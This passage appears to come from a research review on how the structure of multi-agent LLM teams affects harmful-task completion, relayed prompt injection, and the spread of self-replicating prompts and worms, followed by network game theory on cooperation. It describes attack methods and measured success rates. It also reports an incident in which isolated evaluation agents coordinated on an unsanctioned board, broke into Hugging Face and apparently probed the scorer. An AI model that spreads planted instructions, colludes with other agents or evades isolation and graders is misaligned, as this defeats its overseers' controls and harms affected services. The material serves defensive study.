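In the browser, the star completed over four times as many harmful tasks as the complete network. For code, the star completed the fewest of the three teams and the chain by far the most. The desktop results are similar in direction to the code results, but they are weak evidence because the four rates correspond to only two, four, seven and six completed tasks out of 44. GPT-4o could also do almost none of the ordinary desktop tasks, so lack of skill may have prevented some of the harm.

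Small differences elsewhere are uncertain too. Language models judged the runs, and the researchers disagreed with 7% of the judgements when they spot-checked a tenth of the logs they had not yet reviewed. The complete network's three-point advantage in the browser over a single agent could easily be noise.

### Does seeing the whole request explain the difference?

One browser task was to send an email posing as a vendor to obtain confidential project details. GPT-4o refused when it worked alone. In the star topology, the orchestrator told one specialist to fill in the address, subject and text, and another to click "Send". Each step looked routine, and no agent refused.

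Hagag and colleagues attribute this to what each agent can see. A specialist in the star starts every assignment with no history and reads only the orchestrator's latest instruction. They suggest that each agent in the complete network can see the goal and refuse on its own. In the coding chain, a harmful request reaches the later agents as a design to implement, which looks like normal engineering work. If this is right, a densely linked team may be safer against a harmful request because more of its agents can judge the whole request. The protection would come from seeing the full request rather than from the links themselves, so a designer could also provide it in a star by showing the full request to every specialist.

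The refusal rates support part of this explanation. In the browser star, 55 of the 100 harmful requests got past planning, and the specialists refused only two of them. In the coding star, 119 of 160 got past planning, and the specialists refused 51. Part of a malicious program is probably easier to recognise as harmful than a single click.

But the orchestrator read the user's whole request, so limited visibility can't explain why it refused so rarely. It refused only 45% of the browser tasks at the planning stage, compared with 75% when GPT-4o worked alone. When the orchestrator had only one agent to carry out its plans, it refused between 82% and 94%, depending on how the two divided the work. Hagag and colleagues observe that orchestrators divided up harmful tasks without judging whether they were safe. The orchestrator's prompt told it to decide which specialist to use next, which may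 have led the model to treat the request as a scheduling problem.

More context did not reliably make GPT-4o more careful in another part of the study, where all agents could read the full record of the team's actions and reasoning. In the star, the browser specialists still refused 2% of the tasks, which suggests that missing context was not the only reason they refused so rarely. The team completed 33% of the tasks, compared with 31% without the shared record. For code, the shared record raised completed harmful tasks from 17.5% to 23.8% in the star but lowered them from 20.6% to 15.0% in the complete network. This was close to a direct test of visibility, but it isn't decisive because the record may not have included the user's original wording.

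How the work was divided mattered at least as much as the topology. In the browser, stars with two, three and four specialists completed 38%, 27% and 31% of the harmful tasks. An orchestrator with a single executing agent, which barely counts as a star, completed only 3% to 5%. The range from 3% to 38% is wider than the range across the star, the chain and the complete network.

The complete network's safety in the browser seemed to come with worse performance on ordinary tasks. It completed 81.0% of them, or 34 of 42, while the chain completed 40 and the star 41. A team that is worse at ordinary tasks will probably also fail at some harmful ones, but the complete network's high refusal rate suggests that this was not the main reason it completed few harmful tasks. The worse performance was also avoidable, since the complete network with the shared record completed 97.6% of ordinary tasks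 and 8% of harmful ones.

### The same topologies with other models

Hagag and colleagues repeated the browser test with five other models. The table shows the percentage of harmful tasks that each completed.

| Model | Single agent | Star | Chain | Complete network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 10 | 31 | 16 | 7 |
| Qwen3-VL | 9 | 37 | 21 | 20 |
| Llama 70B | 27 | 35 | 26 | 36 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 5 |
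| GPT-5-mini | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0 | 3 | 0 | 0 |

The star was clearly the worst layout for GPT-4o and Qwen3-VL. For Llama 70B, it was level with the complete network, and for Claude Sonnet 4 the complete network was the worst, though only by a few tasks. The complete network largely stopped hurting ordinary performance, as all five of these models completed between 92.9% and 100% of ordinary browser tasks in it.

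GPT-5.4 completed at most 3% of the harmful browser tasks and 1.2% of the harmful coding tasks, whatever the topology. Topology may therefore make little difference when a model has strong refusal training. GPT-5.4 resisted less consistently on the desktop, where it completed 11.4% of the harmful tasks as a single agent and in the chain, and 6.8% in the star and the complete network. An orchestrator with one executing agent completed up to 15.9%, or seven of the 44 tasks. A model that resists harmful instructions in one setting may therefore not resist them in another, even with the same topology.

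None of these results measures contagion, because the harmful request came from the user and there was no compromised agent to influence the others. Hagag and colleagues explicitly exclude compromised agents and instructions hidden in outside content. The complete network's 7% in the browser shows how GPT-4o handled a divided request. A complete network might do much worse at containing an agent that an attacker already controlled.

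### When agents relay the instruction

In *Don't Trust Your Upstream*, Liang, Yin and colleagues (2025) studied planted instructions that had to pass between agents. An instruction first reached an agent that read web pages or files, then had to pass through other agents to one that could run commands on the computer and took input only from other agents. They counted an attack as successful when the planted instruction was carried out.

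The researchers tested five topologies with three models and three software frameworks for building agent teams. Some planted instructions were harmful, such as deleting files, and others were harmless but unrelated to the task. The table gives success rates in per cent, averaged over the frameworks. The first two columns of figures are also averaged over the models. The topology they call a mesh appears to be a partial mesh, because some pairs of agents could reach each other only through other agents.

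| Topology | Harmless instruction | Harmful instruction | Harmful, GPT-4o | Harmful, Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Harmful, DeepSeek-R1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Star | 67 | 61 | 52 | 71 | 61 |
| Tree | 65 | 57 | 48 | 65 | 57 |
| Ring | 61 | 53 | 44 | 64 | 52 |
| Chain | 59 | 49 | 41 | 59 | 47 |
| Partial mesh | 55 | 48 | 46 | 53 | 45 |

With all three models, the star was the most vulnerable layout and the tree was second. The chain was the least vulnerable with GPT-4o, and the partial mesh was the least vulnerable with the other two. According to Liang and colleagues, this is because central agents relay instructions with little loss, while longer or more distributed routes give agents more chances to reword or filter them. The choice of model mattered slightly more than the topology. Averaged over the five layouts, harmful instructions succeeded 46% of the time with GPT-4o and 62% with Claude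 3.7 Sonnet.

Harmful instructions succeeded six to ten percentage points less often than harmless ones, so refusal training seems to have stopped few of the instructions that would otherwise have succeeded. Refusals are unlikely to explain why between 33% and 45% of the harmless instructions also failed. An instruction can get lost as agents pass it on, for instance when one leaves it out of a summary.

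The star ranked last here, but in *Don't Trust Stubborn Neighbors* the centre of a star partly protected the team from a false claim that started at the edge. A centre that hands out work may offer no such protection, because it does not have to weigh a planted instruction against competing opinions and may simply pass it on as the next step of the task. This comparison is tentative because the distance from the entry point to the privileged agent probably varied between topologies. Liang and colleagues also tailored each attack to the topology, so their ranking applies to attacks by a capable attacker who has worked out how the team is organised.

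In *MASTER*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) also found that chains resisted attacks best on average. They attacked teams of five agents over eight rounds, starting from one agent, and compared eight models. Hierarchical teams were the most vulnerable on average, followed by complete networks. Topology made little difference for GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro but a large one for Llama 3 70B.

The researchers attribute the chain's resistance to its having fewer links, but delay may explain part of it. An agent in this experiment stayed silent until a neighbour sent it a message, then received the user's original malicious prompt along with that message. The attack therefore did not depend on agents relaying the harmful wording accurately, and the links mainly determined when each agent joined. If an attack starts at one end of a five-agent chain, the last agent cannot take part before the fifth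 round. The first-round results fit this account, since no model's attack success rate exceeded 20%, or one agent in five. By the third round, Gemini 2.5 Pro's rate had reached 93.8%.

The two experiments also differ on which models are safest. Claude 3.7 Sonnet was the most resistant model in *MASTER*, with an attack success rate of 28.2% after eight rounds, compared with 77.1% for GPT-4o. In Liang and colleagues' experiment, Claude 3.7 Sonnet was the most vulnerable of the three models and GPT-4o the least. One possible reason is that the *MASTER* attack was an open attempt to make agents behave badly, while Liang and colleagues disguised an instruction as part of the work. A model that follows instructions well and refuses obvious harm would resist the open attack but be vulnerable to the disguised one.

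### Is there a ranking of topologies?

No ranking of the layouts holds across these tasks and models. The star was the worst layout for GPT-4o in the browser and for relayed instructions, but the best of the three teams for code. The chain did worst on code and best in *MASTER*. The most consistent finding is that teams with a central or supervising agent are more exposed when an instruction has to travel from one agent to another. This finding comes from two experiments with older models, and in one of them the agents also received the original prompt directly.

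Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Who Speaks, Who Authorizes, Who Acts?*, offer a reason for the lack of a ranking. In their experiments, agents passed on a sometimes false message, such as "the expense is approved", to an agent that could make the payment. The researchers first varied the route but kept the wording that reached the last agent the same. Across GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 5, Nemotron 3 Super and Llama 4 Maverick, none of 27 comparisons showed a clear difference of ten percentage points or more in how often that agent acted. The route alone therefore seems to matter little when the message is fixed, though it could still have small effects.

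The researchers then let the agents along the route rewrite the message. In one approval setting, changing the route cut the rate of actions based on false claims by 33 points for GPT-5.4 and 17 points for Claude Sonnet 5, made no difference for Nemotron, and raised the rate by 7 points for Llama. Ten of the 27 comparisons now showed large effects, but none of the effects recurred in three or more models. Topology's effect may therefore depend mainly on how agents change a message as they pass it on, such as by splitting it into steps or dropping context that would have revealed the harm. Models change messages in different ways, so the same links can help some teams and hurt others.

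A designer can avoid relying on the relaying agents by checking actions just before they take effect. In another of these experiments, Nemotron and Llama requested a protected action in more than half of the trials in which the approval was invalid. The software that controlled the action verified each approval and blocked all of these requests, although such a check cannot tell whether a properly signed approval is true. *MasDrift* (2026) tested whether teams stay within what the user authorised, and its results support a similar solution. Across 600 ordinary tasks, checking each high-impact action against the user's original request kept teams within their limits while reducing the work they completed only slightly. Trusting the chain of delegation did not keep them within those limits.

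## How far do self-replicating prompts travel, and what does a shared channel change?

A self-replicating prompt has to get each agent on its route to pass it on, so it stops wherever an agent drops it or rewords it too much. The first experiments, in 2024, suggested that such prompts could spread through almost any number of agents, but the results depended heavily on which messages each agent could read and how often agents changed partners.

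### The first experiments

Lee and Tiwari (2024), in *Prompt Infection*, tested lines of agents running on GPT-4o and GPT-3.5 Turbo, both now old. The first agent read an outside document containing a self-replicating prompt, and the others worked on its output in turn. In one version, every agent could read the full message history, while in the other, each agent saw only part of the history from the agents before it. The attack succeeded about 20% less often with partial history, because one agent that failed to pass the prompt on protected all the agents after it. With the full history, later agents could still find the prompt in earlier messages.

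The researchers also tried instructions that did not ask to be copied. With partial histories, these rarely got past the second agent. With full histories, they did almost as well as self-replicating prompts when the agents ran on GPT-4o. The self-replicating version had a success rate about 14% higher in most tasks, and in data theft with more than three agents it did slightly worse. The shared history was already doing much of the copying. (GPT-3.5 was different, as self-replication roughly tripled the success rate even with full histories.)

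In a second experiment, Lee and Tiwari paired GPT-4o agents at random for short conversations. The prompt started with one agent and reached everyone in a group of 10 after 4.7 turns and everyone in a group of 50 after about 10.7. The larger group was five times the size but took only 2.3 times as long. The agents recalled only their three highest-ranked memories at a time. In a version where the stored prompt ranked below other memories, it died out after about three turns.

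*Agent Smith* (Gu, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) used random pairing on a much larger scale. Its agents ran on LLaVA-1.5, a small model that can read images, and the harmful content was an image. In every round, half the agents asked a question and the other half answered, and the image could pass only from asker to answerer. The image started with one agent out of 256 and had produced harmful output in 23% of agents by the eighth round, 94% by the sixteenth and nearly all by the twenty-fourth. These figures come from the easier of two settings, in which conversations were short and similar.

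Gu and colleagues describe the spread with one equation. Let c be the share of agents that carry the image, β the chance that a carrier passes it on when it questions an agent without it, and γ the chance that a carrier loses it in a given round. Then

dc/dt = ½βc(1 − c) − γc

The first term represents new carriers. Half of the agents ask questions, a share c of those carry the image, and a share 1 − c of their partners do not. The second term represents carriers that lose the image. At the start almost no partner has the image, so on average each carrier creates β/2 new carriers per round and keeps the image for 1/γ rounds. The invasion factor is the product of these, β/(2γ). If β is 0.8 and γ is 0.1, the factor is 4, and the share of carriers settles at 1 − 2γ/β, or 75%.

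The image spreads exponentially at first, so the number of rounds needed to infect a population grows only logarithmically with its size. If every contact succeeds and no agent loses the image, infecting a billion agents takes only about 14 more rounds than infecting a million.

In the paper's best-known result, the image reached almost all of a million agents in 27 to 31 rounds. The image started in one agent according to the caption, but in 1,024 according to the description of the experiment. The larger number must be right. An agent carrying the image asks questions in half of the rounds and reaches one agent each time, so the number of carriers can grow by at most 50% per round on average. If the image had started in one agent, at most about 290,000 would have carried it after 31 rounds.

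### Why random pairing is a poor guide to fixed networks

The term c(1 − c) is correct only because agents get new partners from the whole population each round. Epidemiologists call such a population well mixed. It has no lasting topology, since any agent may meet any other in the next round.

In a single round each agent has just one link, so the network is extremely sparse. If the pairs never changed, the image could not get beyond the first carrier's partner. Changing the pairs lets it reach every agent, and carriers keep meeting agents that have not seen it. In a fixed network, a carrier's neighbours soon all have the image, and further messages to them do not spread it further.

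The image spreads much more slowly in a ring than under random pairing. In a ring of 256 agents, it can reach only one new agent in each direction per round, so it needs at least 128 rounds to reach them all. In a ring of a million agents, it would need at least half a million. Results from random pairing are therefore a poor guide to how the image would spread in a team where each agent always talks to the same few agents.

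### What each hop costs

The image had another advantage because the agents' software stored and forwarded it unchanged. Text is more likely to be altered if each agent writes it out again.

Suppose that each hop preserves a working instruction with probability 0.9, and that seven agents are linked in one of three ways.

| Seven agents | Hops to the farthest agent | Chance of reaching it | Average chance over the six others |
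|---|---|---|---|
| Complete network | 1 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Star, seed at the edge | 2 | 0.81 | 0.83 |
| Chain, seed at one end | 6 | 0.53 | 0.70 |

These figures cover only the shortest route. In a complete network, an agent that receives a damaged copy may get a better one from another agent, while an agent in a chain has no second source, so the real gap between the two networks could be wider.

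*AgentWorm* (Zhang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) measured the loss per hop on OpenClaw, a widely used open-source program for running personal agents. The study started 90 chains of up to five hops, 30 on each of three routes. On two routes, the agents directed one another to a stored copy of the instruction, so its wording didn't change. Success per hop was 0.86 on one and 0.96 on the other, and average chain length was 4.1 and 4.8. On the third route, each agent had to write the instruction out itself. Success per hop fell to 0.74 and average chain length to 3.0. As the text passed from agent to agent, orders turned into suggestions and details became vaguer.

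A long chain protects much better against text that agents rewrite than against a stored copy. Over six hops, rewritten text with a success rate of 0.74 per hop has a 16% chance of reaching the last agent, while a stored copy with a rate of 0.96 has a 78% chance.

The exact rates need some caution because they probably come from MiniMax-M2.5, the study's default model and the most compliant of the five tested. In single-step tests, the attack succeeded 84% of the time with MiniMax-M2.5 and 40% with Kimi-K2.5, the most resistant model. The chain lengths are also hard to match to the rates. If the attack could travel up to five hops and succeeded at each with probability 0.74, chains would average 2.2 hops. An average of 3.0 fits if the count includes the starting agent, in which case the longest chains had four hops.

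*Autonomous LLM Agent Worms* (Zha and Wang, 2026) reports three-hop chains in each of three agent programs, and a further chain that crossed from one program to another. Zha and Wang report 100% compliance over several hops with GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash, but do not state the number of trials. If there were ten trials, ten successes would still be compatible with a true rate of 74%, so this result does not contradict the losses in *AgentWorm*. They infer that spread could take minutes where agents wake up often to check their tasks, but they report no measured times.

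The instruction spread between programs without being adapted, but it needed a messaging channel that both agents used. When Zha and Wang disabled messaging in one program, the instruction stayed with the agent that had it. So running agents on different software does not stop an instruction from spreading between them if they still read the same channel.

### Copies that spread while their content changes

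*Mind Viruses* (Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues, 2026) reports the longest chains, with up to ten hops. It studied ideas and goals that agents adopt and then urge on others, some harmless, such as a devotion to whales, and others harmful, such as AI supremacy. At each hop, an agent that had adopted the idea exchanged a few messages with one that had not. The second agent then lost its conversation history and kept only its files. The chain continued if those files contained something the agent was likely to pass on.

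Some ideas passed through ten hops mostly intact, while others spread just as readily but became unrecognizable. A message about American dominance became one about the type of computer the agents ran on, and a message about AI rights no longer included a position on rights. The agents tended to reword messages into something they found more acceptable, and they mixed in their own default instructions.

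Testing only whether a message is still being copied would therefore overstate how far the original harm travels, but testing only for the original idea could miss a message that is still multiplying and might change again.

The success rate at each hop also covers only contacts from agents that had adopted something in the previous round. If 80% of contacts succeed at every hop, a message passed along a single chain has only an 11% chance of reaching the tenth agent. But agents in a large population can each contact several others. Papadopoulos and colleagues point out that a message with success rate p tends to multiply once each carrier contacts more than 1/p agents. At 80%, two contacts per carrier are enough, since they produce 1.6 new carriers on average.

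The same researchers compared two topologies in a team of six agents working on a software project. In the complete network, the seeded agent could message everyone. In the two-step network, it could message only one colleague, which could then message the rest. Adoption was low in the two-step network, mostly because the idea didn't spread past that colleague, though in some trials it did. Part of the difference may be because the researchers had refined these messages in the complete network and not in the two-step one.

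The choice of model could affect spread more than the links between agents. Even in the complete network, Claude Haiku 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4 did not adopt the idea of AI supremacy, while Gemini 3 Flash and DeepSeek V3.2 did. Harmless ideas spread more widely.

### Influence without explicit content

Rewording weakens an instruction because its effect depends on its content, but some kinds of influence do not depend on the content of a message. In *Thought Virus*, Weckbecker, Müller and colleagues (2026) told the first of six agents to favour a particular number. In Qwen2.5-7B, the model they used, that number happened to be associated with an animal, such as a lion. The agents then discussed the number along a chain, with messages travelling only forward in one version and in both directions in another.

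Afterwards, all six agents named the animal as their favourite more often than the model normally did, although no message had mentioned it. The effect weakened with each hop. Some of the increase came from simply having a conversation, because agents also named the animal more often after discussing randomly chosen numbers. The useful measure is therefore how much more often agents named the animal after discussing the chosen numbers than after discussing random ones, which is smaller than the total rise.

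Weckbecker and colleagues also looked for numbers that made the model less truthful, and report that prompting one agent with them may lower other agents' accuracy on TruthfulQA. An earlier version of *Thought Virus* had "viral misalignment" in its subtitle. The version listed by ICML has "spreading subliminal biases" instead, which better describes the experiment with animals.

The association between a number and an animal is specific to a particular model. An agent running another model might repeat the number without picking up the bias, and could still pass the number to a third agent that is susceptible. The experiment used only chains, so it does not show whether network density matters. The paper's background discussion cites Shen and colleagues inconsistently, once for the claim that dense networks spread errors less and once for the claim that they spread errors more. The second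 is closer to what Shen and colleagues found.

### Why a shared file acts as a complete network

Counting hops makes sense only if the diagram includes every way one agent can reach another. Diagrams usually show who sends messages to whom and leave out shared files, boards and memories. A safer rule is to draw a link from one agent to another whenever the second can read something the first can write.

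If all six agents in the ring from the first section can also read and write one file, every agent can reach every other in a single step. The network is then complete, even if its diagram shows only a ring. In the seven-agent chain above, a shared file would raise the chance of reaching the farthest agent from 0.53 to 0.90, because that agent could read the original text instead of depending on five other agents to relay it.

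Files also connect agents that never run at the same time. An agent that starts on Tuesday can read what another agent wrote on Monday, even if that agent has since stopped. Other agents can still read an instruction after the agent that introduced it is removed, as long as the text remains in the file.

All six agents on the software team in *Mind Viruses* worked in the same file space and could leave files for one another, so the two-step topology restricted only their messages. The seeded agent could send messages but had no access to files, so it could reach the others only through its one contact. Once that contact adopted the idea, it could pass the idea on through messages or files.

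Access rights determine which links a file creates between agents. If one agent can write to the file and the rest can only read it, all the links run from that agent to the others, as in a one-way star. A reference document that no agent can change creates no links between agents.

A shared channel easily exposes agents to content, but they may not adopt it. Corrections also reach everyone in one step. An agent that reads only the ten latest posts on a busy board will miss most of what others write. If agents divide their attention among many posts, each post may have little influence, as in the fixed-attention case described earlier.

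### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI agents being tested on their hacking skills broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, published a brief independent investigation in August 2026. It reported that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files on an unsanctioned message board, and that about 700 had joined the attack.

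The official diagram showed no links between these agents. If every agent could read and write on the board, the board connected all of the roughly 719,000 possible pairs. That is an upper limit on exposure, because the agents posted nearly 60 items each on average and may not have read every post.

It is harder to say whether the board caused agents to join the attack. The attack may have spread by contagion, with agents reading about it and then taking part. But METR concluded that the attack seemed aimed mainly at understanding how the evaluation's scorer worked, rather than at stealing the answers, and agents running on the same model and facing the same scorer might have reached the same plan separately. Agents could also have had the aim already and got only the means from the board, for instance if many were looking for a way in and one of them posted it.

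The totals fit all three explanations. Of the 1,200 agents, 700 (58%) joined, but that count does not show how many would have joined on their own. Contagion is still possible even though roughly 500 agents stayed out, since exposure rarely persuades every agent.

The order in which agents joined would be more informative if it could be matched to what each had read. If the board led agents to join, they should have joined mostly after reading about the attack, and agents that had not read about it should have joined much less often. If the shared task alone was enough to lead them to the attack, many should have begun before reading anything relevant. Timing could still mislead, because agents that start the same task together may reach the same idea at about the same time, and agents already interested in the scorer would be more likely to read posts about it.

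A comparison run without the board, in a sealed copy of the environment, would give stronger evidence. If just as many agents attacked, the board would have affected how they coordinated but not how many took part. The failure of isolation would be equally serious either way, because agents meant to work alone had found a way to exchange tens of thousands of messages.

### Open platforms

Agents from many owners already meet on public platforms. Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, had tens of thousands of them at its peak, according to Papadopoulos and colleagues. OpenClaw had more than 40,000 active installations in April 2026, by the project's own count. All the experiments on self-replicating prompts took place in simulations or closed test systems, so their figures for large populations are projections.

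Zhang and colleagues projected what would happen among 40,000 OpenClaw agents if each contacted five others per cycle. They assumed that every contact succeeded at the rate from their single-step tests. If all agents ran on MiniMax-M2.5, each carrier would create 5 × 0.84 = 4.2 new carriers per cycle at first, and the instruction would come close to its maximum reach in seven or eight cycles. (The paper also gives a figure of about five cycles, but growth from one carrier at that rate would produce at most 3,800 in five cycles, less than a tenth of the population.)

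With Kimi-K2.5, each carrier would still create two new ones. If operators cleaned up 5% of the affected agents in each cycle, 95% to 97% of the population would carry the instruction in the long run, depending on the model. If they cleaned up half, 37% to 58% would carry it.

Like *Agent Smith*, this projection has the weakness of treating the population as well mixed. It also leaves out the loss from rewording that the researchers measured in their own chains. They expect real spread to be slower, since other messages compete for an agent's attention and people may notice something odd. The projection also depends heavily on the assumed number of contacts. With one contact per cycle instead of five, and half of the affected agents cleaned up each cycle, the instruction dies out.

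On a public platform, though, the number of contacts could be far higher than five. Suppose that a post persuades only one reader in a thousand to repost it. It would almost always fail at the first hop of a chain. But if each post had 5,000 readers, it would at first lead to five reposts on average. Low success rates in tests with pairs of agents are therefore weak evidence that a channel with thousands of readers is safe.

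## Does the clustering that supports cooperation also speed contagion?

When agents work for different owners, as on a public platform, each can gain by accepting help and giving none. Game theory on networks offers one remedy, called network reciprocity. If agents deal mostly with a few neighbours, those that help tend to end up beside others that help, and the benefits they exchange can sustain their cooperation. A designer might therefore want small, tight neighbourhoods, but these might also spread errors and attacks further.

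The answer depends on whether the worry is about density or clustering. Two networks can have the same density but different clustering, like the two six-agent partial meshes in the first section.

### Fewer neighbours make cooperation easier

Ohtsuki, Hauert and colleagues (2006), in *A simple rule for the evolution of cooperation on graphs and social networks*, studied a game in which a cooperator gives up c of its own payoff for each of its neighbours, and each neighbour gains b. A defector gives up nothing and provides nothing, but still gains b from each cooperator next to it. At each step, one randomly chosen agent copies a neighbour's strategy, and is somewhat more likely to copy a neighbour with a higher payoff. Biologists call this death–birth updating, because in their version an individual dies and its neighbours' offspring compete for the empty place. Nowak, Tarnita and Antal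 (2010), in *Evolutionary dynamics in structured populations*, note that it can also describe social learning.

If every agent has k neighbours, selection favours cooperation when

b/c > k

"Favours" here means only that a single cooperator, placed at random among N agents, has a better than 1/N chance of eventually converting everyone. Its chance would be exactly 1/N if strategies made no difference to payoffs. In a network of 100 agents, cooperation could be favoured and still fail 98% of the time.

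To see why the rule holds, suppose that a cooperator and a defector are both neighbours of an agent that is about to copy someone. Anything this agent gives, it gives to both, so the difference in their payoffs comes from their other k − 1 neighbours. Neighbours often have the same strategy because one copied the other, and on average the cooperator has one more cooperating neighbour than the defector. This gives it an extra b, but helping its k neighbours costs it ck, so its payoff is higher than the defector's if b > ck. With a benefit of 5 and a cost of 1, the cooperator is ahead by 1 when agents have four neighbours and behind by 3 when they have eight.

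This calculation assumes that the network is much larger than k and that selection is weak, so payoffs have only a small effect on whom an agent copies. In simulations with 100 and 500 agents, the rule worked well for rings, lattices and random networks, and slightly less well for networks with hubs.

The rule fails for a star. A six-agent star has an average degree of 1.67, so the rule suggests that any ratio above 1.67 is enough to support cooperation. But Nowak and colleagues report an exact result for stars of every size, which implies that a star supports cooperation no better than a large population in which everyone meets everyone, so no ratio is enough. The average degree also underestimated the invasion factor for contagion in a star.

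The way agents learn matters as much as the network. If an agent considers its own strategy alongside its neighbours' when choosing which to adopt, the required ratio rises to k + 2. If the agents with the highest payoffs instead act first and impose their strategy on a random neighbour, selection never favours cooperation, because the competing cooperator and defector are then directly linked and the defector benefits from the cooperator's help.

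Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *Imitation dynamics on networks with incomplete information*, derived one formula for rules in which a randomly chosen agent may copy a neighbour. It includes the weight θ that this agent gives to its own strategy and pay. In a large network where agents see all their neighbours' results, their formula reduces to

b/c > k(1 + θ)/(1 − θ)

With four neighbours, the required ratio is 4 if agents give themselves no weight, 6 if that weight is 0.2 and 12 if it is 0.5. *Don't Trust Stubborn Neighbors* found that giving weight to one's own view protected agents from false claims, but the same trait may make it harder for cooperation to spread.

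### Small teams have little room for cooperation

Most experiments with language models use five or six agents, far too few for the assumption that N is much larger than k. Taylor, Day and Wild (2007), in *Evolution of cooperation in a finite homogeneous graph*, derived a version for networks of any size, provided that any two agents could swap places without changing the network's structure:

b/c > (N − 2) / (N/k − 2)

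The required ratio is 3.4 for two linked rings of 18 agents each, where every agent has three neighbours. This is close to the simple rule's value of 3. For two linked rings of five agents each, the ratio is 6. Taylor and colleagues checked the formula by simulating networks of 6 to 20 agents with three neighbours each, running each setting 10,000 times. The formula predicted well when selection favoured cooperation.

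In a ring of six agents, N/k is 3, so the ratio must exceed 4/1 = 4. With three neighbours per agent, N/k − 2 is zero and no ratio is enough. With four or five, it is negative, and helping is a losing strategy however large the benefit. In general, helping can succeed only if each agent has fewer than N/2 neighbours, because help strengthens the agents that a cooperator competes with, and in a small dense team those are nearly all the other agents.

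The next table applies the formula to the 32-agent example used earlier for the invasion factor. It assumes that each link produces 0.04 adoptions and that every agent combines independent signals, each right 65% of the time.

| Neighbours per agent | Benefit-to-cost ratio needed | Invasion factor | Accuracy of each agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.1 | 0.08 | 72% |
| 4 | 5 | 0.16 | 76% |
| 8 | 15 | 0.32 | 83% |
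| 15 | 225 | 0.60 | 89% |
| 16 | None is enough | 0.64 | 90% |
| 31 | None is enough | 1.24 | 96% |

Sparse networks are therefore better for both cooperation and containment, as long as each new link adds exposure. But sparsity conflicts with accuracy. Niu, Shu and Zhao's 90% target requires at least 16 neighbours, the point at which cooperation becomes impossible at any ratio.

### What clustering adds to cooperation

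Clustering does not appear in either formula. Wang and colleagues point out that when agents help their neighbours one at a time, the required ratio depends only on N and k, and that later work extended this result to all networks whose agents have equal degree. In a network of 100 agents with four neighbours each, the ratio is 4.26 whether or not those neighbours are linked to each other. Cooperators in this model benefit from being next to one another, but triangles add nothing to that benefit, so the popular idea that cooperators survive by forming tight clusters is misleading here.

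The result is about a lone cooperator. When there are several, their starting arrangement could matter. Chen, McAvoy and Nowak (2016), in *Fixation Probabilities for Any Configuration of Two Strategies on Regular Graphs*, derived a condition that covers every arrangement. Richter (2019), in *Evolution of Cooperation for Multiple Mutant Configurations on All Regular Graphs*, studied networks of up to 14 agents and found that the number of closed loops of certain lengths predicts how strongly a network favours cooperation. The sparse networks that favoured cooperation most consisted of blocks joined at single agents.

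Clustering also helps when agents cooperate in groups. In Wang and colleagues' group game, each agent forms a group with all its neighbours. Cooperators each pay c into a common pot, which grows by a factor r before the whole group shares it equally. With four neighbours, a group has five members, so if r is below 5 each agent gets back less than it put in and is better off paying nothing. For large networks with a clustering of C, selection favours cooperation under death–birth updating if

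r > (k + 1)² / ((k − 1)C + k + 3)

With k = 4, the threshold is 25/7 = 3.57 without clustering and 25/8.5 = 2.94 with clustering of 0.5. The lower threshold is a real advantage, though cooperation is possible in both networks.

The effect can be much larger when payoffs strongly determine whom agents copy. *Effect of spatial structure on the evolution of cooperation* (Roca, Cuesta and Sánchez, 2008) simulated games on regular lattices with four, six and eight neighbours and on random networks of the same degree, which separates the effect of clustering from that of having few neighbours. Lattices with four neighbours have no triangles, and their results were close to those of the random networks. Lattices with six and eight neighbours, where clustering is 0.40 and 0.43, gave clearly different results from the random networks.

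The effect of clustering on cooperation depended on the game. In a stag hunt, where an agent does best by cooperating if its partner does too, clustering helped under every copying rule, though only slightly under one of them. In a prisoner's dilemma, where defecting always gives a higher payoff, clustering helped noticeably when agents always copied the neighbour with the highest payoff, but hardly at all under the other rules. In a snowdrift game, where an agent does best by doing the opposite of its partner, clustering could reduce cooperation.

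Roca and colleagues also rewired about 1% of the links in the lattices at random. This creates shortcuts that greatly reduce the distance between agents but leaves most triangles in place. Cooperation stayed almost the same, so in these simulations it depended on local triangles and hardly at all on the distance between agents.

High clustering alone does not always promote cooperation. *Evolutionary game theory* (2009) explains that networks made of complete groups joined by a few links have high clustering, but their results resemble those of a square lattice with none. Cooperation benefits from triangles that overlap. The review *Evolutionary games on graphs* likewise attributes an additional boost to cooperation to overlapping triangles that connect across the network.

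Clustering can also strengthen whichever strategy is already more common. In *Evolutionary game on networks with high clustering coefficient* (2015), more clustering increased the share of the majority strategy under all four copying rules tested. A clustered network may therefore preserve defection just as well as cooperation once either is common.

### One exposure or several

The effect of clustering on contagion depends on how many exposures an agent needs. In a simple contagion, one exposure can be enough, as with a virus or a piece of news. In a complex contagion, an agent adopts something only after several neighbours have done so. In *Complex Contagions and the Weakness of Long Ties* (2007), Damon Centola and Michael Macy gave risky social movements, avant-garde fashions and unproven technologies as examples. They found that links between distant parts of a network, which speed up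 simple contagion, can hinder complex contagion. A single long link brings only one exposure, so the number of links between two regions matters as well as their length.

Two large networks in which every agent has four neighbours show the difference. In the clustered ring, each agent is linked to the two nearest agents on each side. An agent's four neighbours form six pairs, three of which are linked, so clustering is 0.5. In the random network, an agent's four neighbours are spread at random, so they are rarely linked to one another.

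If one exposure is always enough, a seed in the clustered ring reaches four new agents in every step, for a total of 13 agents after three steps, including the seed. In the random network, the seed's four neighbours can each reach three new agents, and each of those can reach three more, for a total of up to 1 + 4 + 12 + 36 = 53 after three steps. Clustering slows the spread because neighbours keep sending the content to agents that have already received it.

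Now suppose that agents need two exposures, and that two neighbouring agents in the clustered ring start with the content. The next agent on each side is linked to both of them, so it adopts the content. The agent after that is linked to this new adopter and to one of the starting agents, so it adopts too. The content advances by one agent in each direction per step until every agent has adopted it. In the random network, with 1,000 agents, the chance that the two starting agents share a neighbour is under 1%, so the content almost always stops at once.

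| Four neighbours per agent, large network | Clustered ring | Random network |
|---|---|---|
| Clustering | 0.5 | Close to 0 |
| Spectral radius | 4 | 4 |
| Ratio needed for cooperation between pairs | 4 | 4 |
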